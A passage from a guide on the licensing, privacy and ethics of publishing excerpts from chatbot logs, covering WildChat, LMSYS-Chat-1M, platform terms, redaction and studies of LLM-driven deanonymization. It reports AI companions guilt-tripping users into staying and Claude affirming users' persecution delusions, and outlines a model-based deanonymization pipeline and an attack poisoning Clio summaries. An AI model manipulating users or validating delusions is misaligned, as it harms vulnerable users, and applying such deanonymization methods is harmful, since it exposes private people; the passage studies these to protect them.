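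| Model terms | Compliance with a model's own terms when using its direct outputs | The terms may have changed since 2023 |
| Deletion | Prompt deletion of all or part of the data whenever the team asks, with written confirmation on request | It doesn't mention excerpts already in print |
| Termination | An end to all use, and destruction of all copies and related materials, if the team ends the agreement, for which it needs no reason | "Related materials" might include the researcher's labels |

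The ban on transfers causes the most trouble. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 of the English conversations for abuse aimed at chatbots. They read the agreement as prohibiting redistribution, so they released their code, summary tables and text-free data, and paraphrased their examples. They share the messages only with people who have also accepted the agreement. This is sensible, although another licence-holder is still, strictly speaking, a third party.

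Zeng and colleagues also had a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples of the messages. Sending text to an AI company's servers could count as disclosing it to a third party too. Researchers can avoid that question by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

Zheng and colleagues printed users' prompts in the appendix of their own paper, but other researchers can't rely on that as a precedent. They wrote the agreement for people who download the data, and didn't need permission under it themselves.

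### The same exchange in both collections

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a devoted friend, tells it about her divorce and says goodnight. The chatbot replies that it will sit alone in the dark until she returns. She apologises and stays. A researcher finds a chat like this in each collection, along with 300 similar ones.

| What the researcher wants to publish | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
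|---|---|---|
| Two lines in a paper | The licence allows it, with credit | Probably allowed, but open to dispute |
| The full chat online | The licence allows it, but the user's privacy and copyright remain | Probably forbidden |
| 300 labelled chats, with text | Allowed under ODC-BY, with the same reservations about privacy and copyright | Forbidden on any ordinary reading |
| Labels and conversation numbers, without text | Allowed | Probably allowed |

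WildChat's licence, ODC-BY, allows the researcher to quote the two lines, because it lets anyone reuse insubstantial parts of a database for any purpose. It requires a notice when a published work results from using a substantial part, arguably including a study that searched the whole collection. The notice takes one sentence, so the researcher may as well include it. One full chat out of a million is probably insubstantial too, but publishing it would expose the story of the divorce for no good reason.

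Quoting two lines of a WildChat conversation could expose the rest of it, because a reader may be able to find the conversation by entering those lines in Ai2's search tool for the dataset. Paraphrasing them makes this much harder.

The labelled subset is a modified version of the database, so under ODC-BY the researcher may share it outside their own organisation "only under the terms of this License" and may not add restrictions. The researcher therefore can't make recipients promise not to identify users, even though that promise would protect users. *EduWild* (2026), a collection of conversations with chatbots that teachers set up, plans to require this promise, and can do so because it is releasing its own data.

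When Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, it told users that works derived from the dataset didn't have to carry that licence. This is looser than the licence's text seems to allow, at least for a modified database. A researcher who wants to restrict access to a WildChat subset should ask Ai2 for written permission.

Researchers still have to decide whether it is ethical to publish what a licence permits. Gupta and colleagues released the WildChat conversations they had identified as fiction, built a public website for browsing them, and printed several versions of one user's prompt for a time-travel romance, with dates and times. They acknowledged that some risk to users might remain, but thought that users' consent and the public's need to know justified the study. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026), which Antoniak and Walsh also helped to write, came out three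 months later. It paraphrased every example and released conversation numbers and labels without the text. The second approach is better for research on manipulation, where the surrounding chat is likely to be more personal than a story prompt.

There is a fairly good case that the LMSYS-Chat-1M agreement lets researchers print two lines. Two lines are not "the dataset" in the ordinary sense, and the deletion clause refers to the dataset "in whole or in part" while the transfer clause omits that phrase. A research licence would also be of limited use if nobody could show an example. However, "disclose" is a broad word, and a lawyer could argue that a ban on disclosing the whole also covers its parts. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), which draws on both collections and a third, includes two de-identified excerpts in its supplement but no raw logs. That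 shows how one team handled the risk but doesn't settle what the agreement means.

The researcher can ask the LMSYS team for permission, or reproduce the exchange on a test account and quote that instead. Posting the full chat is much harder to defend, because it would give the public a complete record that is otherwise available only to people who accept the agreement.

### When a user asks for deletion after publication

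Suppose the woman in the example recognises her goodnight message in a published paper and asks Ai2 to remove the chat. Deshmukh and colleagues report that Ai2 has removed some users from WildChat at their request. If it removed her too, later downloads wouldn't include her chat, but older copies would stay on other people's computers. Under ODC-BY, Ai2 can stop distributing a database, but that doesn't cancel the licences of people who already have it, so the researcher would have no duty to Ai2 to remove the quotation.

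The LMSYS-Chat-1M team could order the researcher to delete the conversation. The order would cover copies the researcher possesses or controls, such as on a laptop, a backup drive or the project's website, but would be unlikely to cover a journal's archived copy or a reader's printout.

The GDPR may also give the woman the right to ask the researcher to erase her personal data, with exceptions for free expression and for research that erasure would seriously impair. A researcher could use the research exception more easily for the data behind a statistic than for a quotation.

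Whatever the law requires, the decent response is for the researcher to replace the quotation in the online version with a paraphrase, ask the journal and any archive to do the same, and add a dated note that doesn't repeat the words. The count of manipulative chats can stay. WildChat had no accounts, so the woman may be unable to prove that the chat was hers, and demanding a passport would mean collecting more personal data than the chat contained. A plausible request should be enough, because removing one excerpt does little harm to the paper.

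Preprint servers generally keep earlier versions of a paper online, so a quotation may remain available even if a later version removes it. Every quoted conversation is therefore worth checking against the latest WildChat release shortly before publication. Releasing conversation numbers instead of text also helps with later deletion requests, because anyone who rebuilds the subset has to fetch the text from the current WildChat, where the deleted chat no longer appears.

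### OpenAI's terms

When researchers produce a conversation on their own account, the provider's terms apply instead of a dataset licence. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 give users whatever rights the company has in the chatbot's answers, so OpenAI can't easily use copyright to stop someone from publishing them. The terms prohibit users from presenting the answers as human writing, extracting them automatically or getting round safety measures.

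Those last two rules affect how researchers test a chatbot more than what they publish. A team that runs a script on ChatGPT's website or uses a jailbreak may break the contract and face a claim like the one X brought against CCDH. The terms don't forbid publishing test results, and OpenAI says in its sharing and publication policy that it welcomes research into its models' weaknesses. Providers often revise their terms, so a team should save the version in force on the day of each test.

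Some software companies' terms forbid customers to publish performance tests. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose benchmark embarrassed the database company Oracle in the 1980s. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form terms that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of a product. A university that negotiated its own contract with a provider can't count on that protection.

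OpenAI's terms bind the account holder, and the employer too if the account belongs to an organisation. Hartford, a software developer, argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that these obligations don't transfer to people who later receive the data. This is a reasonable reading of how contracts work. On that reading, OpenAI's terms applied to Ai2 when it ran WildChat's chatbots, but they don't bind a researcher merely because she downloads the resulting dataset. The LMSYS agreement is different because everyone who accepts it promises to follow the terms of the model they quote.

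### Reddit's terms

People who post on Reddit keep the rights to what they write and give Reddit a licence to use it. That licence doesn't extend to researchers, who need the writer's permission or a copyright exception for quotation.

Reddit's user agreement forbids collecting data from the site without permission, whether automatically or by hand. Taken literally, this rule requires a student who copies ten posts about Replika into a spreadsheet to get Reddit's consent. The company is unlikely to pursue her, but it has acted against large-scale collection, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping the site. Academics can apply for access to Reddit's data for non-commercial research. Those granted access must remove posts that users later delete, a stronger duty than any in ODC-BY. The agreement doesn't stop researchers from reporting what they found.

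Reddit's terms clearly bind people who created an account. Reddit also treats visiting the site as acceptance, but American courts are less willing to enforce terms on someone who never clicked to agree. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not bar the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so a court could decide differently about Reddit's.

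A screenshot can involve several of these contracts. If a Replika user posts a screenshot of the app's farewell message on Reddit, she has accepted both companies' terms. A researcher who finds it there while logged in has accepted Reddit's terms but not Replika's. Neither company can consent on the user's behalf to having her side of the conversation appear in a paper.

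## Does removing names protect the people in a conversation excerpt?

Removing names protects people less than they would probably expect, because someone's job or a series of events in their life can also identify them. It is usually the first thing researchers do before they publish or share a conversation, and software can do it in seconds.

Most redaction software combines two methods. Pattern matching searches for text in a fixed format, such as email addresses or phone numbers. Name recognition uses a model trained to label words as people, places or organisations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes using both on donated ChatGPT histories and replacing the detected text with labels such as PERSON and LOCATION.

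Both methods would probably leave in a phrase like "the only midwife on the island", which can identify someone without naming them. They would probably also leave in a divorce, a house move and a lawsuit in the same spring, or an odd turn of phrase that the user's friends would recognise immediately. The software also removes names that don't need removing. In a role play, it deletes a fictional character's name as readily as the name of the user's husband.

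### What redaction left in WildChat

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) looked for personal details in WildChat, a set of conversations that its makers had already run through Microsoft's redaction tool, Presidio. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking only one from each scrambled internet address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They left out very short conversations and those that began with the same 20 characters as another.

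A second detector still flagged personal information in more than 70% of the sample. GPT-4 labelled the conversations by topic and found sexual content in 6.3%, health in 4.1%, personal relationships in 3.3% and mental health in 2.0%. One user had typed a real passport number.

The 70% figure overstates the problem, because the detector also counted names of organisations and sometimes mistook computer code for a web address. Many of the people it flagged were characters in stories. The finding about topics matters more for excerpts, because someone who asks how much cannabis to put in a drink reveals something private without giving a name. According to Gupta and colleagues, WildChat's makers removed more of the data after Mireshghallah and colleagues alerted them.

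Two newer studies used the same set of ChatGPT histories, donated by paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations. Neither figure is evidence of a change since WildChat, because the users and definitions were different.

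Zaman and Garimella also removed every message in which a model had detected users describing themselves, then asked a language model to guess the users' demographics from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign that the user was male, and so mistook half of the women for men. Someone's country isn't enough to identify them, but it narrows the list of candidates, and a wrong guess could point to somebody else.

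### Searching for a quoted sentence

The simplest way to trace a quotation is to type it into a search engine. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tried this with 22 research reports that used Reddit posts. Three reports contained word-for-word quotes, and Reagle found 38 of their 41 sources. For the other 19, the researchers said they had reworded the posts, but Reagle traced at least one source in 11 of these reports, and about 53 of their roughly 135 sources in total.

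Some of the rewording was very light, with one report adding a single adjective to a twenty-word phrase and another changing little except the punctuation. Naming the forum and the year made the search easier. Reagle also found posts that users had since deleted, because an outside archive had kept copies.

Someone who finds a quoted post online learns only the account name, but can then read everything else the user wrote under that name, which may mention a town or an employer. A private chatbot conversation has no public original to find unless the user posted a screenshot or the chat is in a searchable collection such as WildChat.

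### Combining clues

Clues that seem harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and one in 100,000 of them, or 500 people, restores fairground rides. If one in 500 of those restorers had a fire at work this year, only one person is likely to fit both descriptions.

Detectives have long been able to identify people from details in their writing, but it took hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate this. A language model extracts facts from someone's posts, a search finds profiles with a similar meaning, and a model then compares the best candidates and rates its confidence in the match. The researchers tested this by linking accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the matches were correct, search alone found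 the right profile for 4.4% of people, and adding the comparison raised that to 45.1%.

The best-known target of re-identification attempts is a set of interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details redacted. An AI interviewer had questioned 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. Three studies tried to work out who the participants were. The first was *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026). *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later tried to identify participants across the whole collection.

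| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches | How the researchers confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed published work | 6 (25%) | Read each interview against the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 (27%) | Judged by hand, and rejected 2 other matches |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | Accepted a match if the same person came up in at least three of four runs |

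Each of Li's attempts cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. A match with a paper only narrows the search to its authors, but some of the six works were theses, which have one author.

No study had the participants' real names to check against. Wen and Li's method filters out lucky guesses. Their main search named a person for 72 interviews, but only 42 of those matches held up, and a second method added one more. A model can still make the same mistake four times, however. For an ordinary participant, 3.4% is a better guide to the risk of being identified than 25%, because the two earlier studies chose scientists whose work was easy to look up. But Wen and Li used a small model, and a stronger one might well find more matches.

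When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a fair answer if participants understood what they had agreed to. However, the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may share participants' data with selected researchers or journalists, depending on what participants choose during the session.

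Success rates are much higher in tests where the researchers already know who each person is. Lermen and colleagues correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users from edited profiles and gave the wrong name for 25. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, and the five best model set-ups each identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. The people in both tests had put a lot about themselves online under their own names, so these rates overstate the risk for most users of a companion app.

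The tests also measure only what a stranger can find on the web, not what a relative or colleague would recognise.

### How much do disguises help?

Wen and Li also tested several ways to disguise 143 of their synthetic interviews, all of which at least one model had already solved. Across 12 model set-ups, the average success rate was 75% with no further protection, 62% after redaction with Presidio, 46% after redaction plus paraphrase, and 34% after replacing true details with plausible false ones.

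Average results overstate the protection, because an attacker can try several models. After redaction, at least one of the 12 models still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. With false details, at least one succeeded in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

An invented excerpt shows what a researcher loses with each step of anonymisation. Ellen tells her AI companion that she has to go to bed because she is due in Port Ellery at seven to repaint the carousel horses. It is her first job since the fire in March and Tom's departure. The companion answers: "So you're leaving me too, Ellen? Tom walked out, and you know how that felt. The horses have waited since March. They can wait another hour." Ellen apologises and stays.

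| Step | What readers now see | Clues removed | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | "So you're leaving me too, PERSON? PERSON walked out, and you know how that felt." The horses and the fire remain. | Both names and the town | Little, though identical labels make the reply confusing |
| Generalisation | She has an early start, her first job in months and since her partner left. The reply mentions "your partner" and "the work". | Her trade, the fire and the month | How closely the reply followed what she had said |
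| Paraphrase | The companion likened a user's goodnight to her partner's departure and urged her to start work late. She apologised and stayed. | Any wording that a search could find | The word "too", which carries the accusation, and the reader's chance to judge the tone |
| Category | The companion used a personal loss to discourage a user from leaving. | Almost everything | The act itself, so nobody can dispute the label |

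Redacting names does very little to protect Ellen, because anyone who searches for news of a carousel fire will probably find the town, and then the firm that repaints the horses. Generalising the details protects her much better and keeps most of the evidence, although Tom might still recognise the story.

The best version to print probably combines paraphrase with a short quotation. The researcher can say that a user had mentioned a break-up, quote "So you're leaving me too?" and report that she stayed, so that readers see the sentence that persuaded her. Reagle left out phrases of ten words or fewer because they were too short for a meaningful search, so quoting five common words is fairly safe, though an unusual phrase of that length might still be traceable in a collection like WildChat.

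### Paraphrases and composites

Reagle's results show that paraphrasing can disguise a source if the researcher does it carefully. Reagle could not find the eight sources that one scholar had disguised by searching for each new version and rewording it until nothing came up. Another scholar had tested only with a general Google search, and Reagle traced 12 of that scholar's 17 sources by limiting the search to Reddit. In one team, original quotations ended up back in the manuscript during revision because everyone thought someone else had paraphrased them. *Recommendations for the Ethical Disguise of Online Sources* suggests keeping a shared spreadsheet that lists each phrase, its source and its disguise.

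Software can do the rewording, but the results need checking. *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise* (2023) describes an automated method and tests it on a research retrieval system instead of Google. In *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of how people with obsessive-compulsive disorder use chatbots, one person had written about using ChatGPT to "confess", which in this disorder can mean carrying out a compulsion. Microsoft's Copilot reworded this as sharing "some really personal confessions", which lost the clinical meaning. The study's author reworded the quotations by hand.

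The same thing could easily happen with manipulation. "You can go if you want" and "You're free to leave" mean nearly the same, but the first can sound sulky. Someone who hasn't seen the study's conclusions should compare each paraphrase with the original and say whether it makes the chatbot sound better or worse.

A composite combines details from several people into one invented case. This hides individuals well, since no real person matches the whole description, but it is a poor way to accuse a company. If a researcher takes the most alarming line from each of three chats, the composite will be worse than any conversation that took place, and the provider can truthfully say that its product never produced it. Composites also annoy some academics. A researcher told Reagle that an audience of sociologists was upset to learn that the quotations and images on screen were not authentic. A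 composite is acceptable for explaining a tactic in general, if the researcher labels it as a composite and doesn't name a product.

### Re-creation with a test account

A researcher can test the app with an invented conversation that keeps only the structure of the original, such as a goodbye after news of a break-up. If the app gives another guilt-inducing reply, the researcher can quote it word for word.

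This shows that the product can behave this way, but not that it did so to Ellen. The provider may have changed the model since, and the product may treat an invented user differently. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared synthetic mental-health conversations with real ones. Both kinds revealed about nine personal attributes on average, but the synthetic patients gave their age, sex and education less often. A chatbot that adapts to such details might well answer the synthetic patients differently.

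The number of attempts belongs beside the excerpt. A reply that appeared in 8 of 10 attempts is strong evidence, while one that appeared once in 200 mostly reflects the tester's persistence. If the app never repeats the behaviour, it may be rare or the provider may have fixed it, and the researcher can't tell which.

The excerpt needs the same label as any other test chat, because readers can't spot an invented conversation. The 30 people Wen and Li asked to tell real interviews from synthetic ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

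### Reporting only totals

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 without printing any of them. Sharma and McCain were both at Anthropic when the study appeared. They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways they might regret. One Claude model screened out irrelevant chats and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without anyone reading them, then grouped similar cases, and a model described each group using illustrative phrases rather than exact quotations.

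The most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's sense of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The descriptions are detailed enough to be useful. One describes a group of conversations in which Claude repeatedly told users that they were right about being watched or persecuted, with words such as "CONFIRMED".

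Publishing ratings and summaries instead of excerpts protects users well and can cover far more conversations. But outsiders can't read the conversations to check the ratings or find out whether a phrase in a summary was typical. Sharma and colleagues published their rating prompts, so others can test them on public chats, but good results there wouldn't prove that the ratings of Claude users' conversations were right.

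The accuracy check leaves room for doubt. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating counts as agreement even when the human chose "moderate". Small error rates also matter when the event is rare. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and if the model wrongly rated one conversation in 3,000 as severe, that would account for 500 of those 1,140.

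Sharma and colleagues also used the sizes of Clio's groups to estimate how often each kind of distortion occurred, and found that flattering agreement was the most common. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against reading groups as precise measurements, because their boundaries shift from run to run and their descriptions tend to "assume the worst". This warning applies to the ranking, but not to the overall rates, which come from separate ratings.

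Totals aren't perfectly private either. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, planted misleading chats in a local copy of Clio and recovered an invented patient's illness from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system. In a small study, totals can identify someone without any attack. If a table reports one pregnant user among 19 people, her friends know which row is hers. To prevent this, the research team can merge small categories until each contains several people.

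### Letting a few outsiders read the transcripts

Someone outside the team needs to check a claim about a named product, and may have to see the real conversations to do so. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations, but gave them only grouped results. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are "hard to catch" because "no one can read the underlying conversations." The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

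The agreements allowed the partners to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, which is an advance. Anthropic still reviewed every group before release and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. It gave the researchers a reason each time, but they had to trust its account of what the removed groups contained.

If the donors agreed to it, a university that holds donated logs could also let two or three reviewers from outside the team read a random sample of conversations on a locked computer, with no internet connection and no way to copy text. The sample should include conversations that the team labelled as harmless, since reviewers who see only the worst cases can't detect what the team missed. The reviewers should label the sample before seeing the team's labels, and the paper should report how often the two sets of labels matched.

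The strongest evidence is often too personal to print, so secure access suits it best. Ordinary readers then have to trust the reviewers, so it helps if the reviewers sign their names and have no connection with the company or its competitors. The provider will want to see the transcripts too, but it could probably match them to its users' accounts, so researchers can give it the date, the version and a re-created example instead.

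### Deciding whether to print an excerpt

The first question is whether the disclosure needs the exact wording. It usually does if the dispute will be about tone, or if the company is likely to deny that its product produces such replies. Even then, it may be enough to quote the chatbot's sentence and describe in general terms what the user had said. If the point is how often something happens, a count is better than a quotation.

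If the exact wording is needed, researchers next have to consider who could recognise the person. Anthropic's privacy rules for outside studies use a hypothetical "motivated intruder", a competent stranger who uses every public source and the best AI models. Researchers can imitate this intruder by searching for the excerpt themselves, preferably with a model on the university's own computers. Two of the five best models in Wen and Li's test can run that way, though their web searches could still reveal details. A failed search is only mildly reassuring, because next year's models will be better and the excerpt will still be in print.

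It is harder to test whether people who know the user would recognise them. The user is the best judge of what a former partner, a manager or a sister would recognise, so researchers should ask the user if possible. Otherwise, they should assume that anyone mentioned in the conversation will read the excerpt and knows roughly when the conversation took place.

How much of that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm recognition would do. *Spinning words as disguise* lists health, relationships, employment and legal standing among the things at stake, and adds that people can feel embarrassed or face harassment even if nobody learns their real name. Anthropic similarly says that narrowing a group to twenty possible people matters little when the subject is swimming but a great deal when it is ending a relationship.

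Being recognised could do Ellen serious harm. Tom might use the conversation in a dispute over money or children, and her employer might wonder about the late start. The five quoted words are worth printing because they show the tactic and could come from thousands of break-ups, but the researcher should leave out the carousel. If a user had told the companion about a crime or a plan to leave a violent partner, even a small chance of recognition would be too much, and the researcher should print a re-created conversation or only the count.
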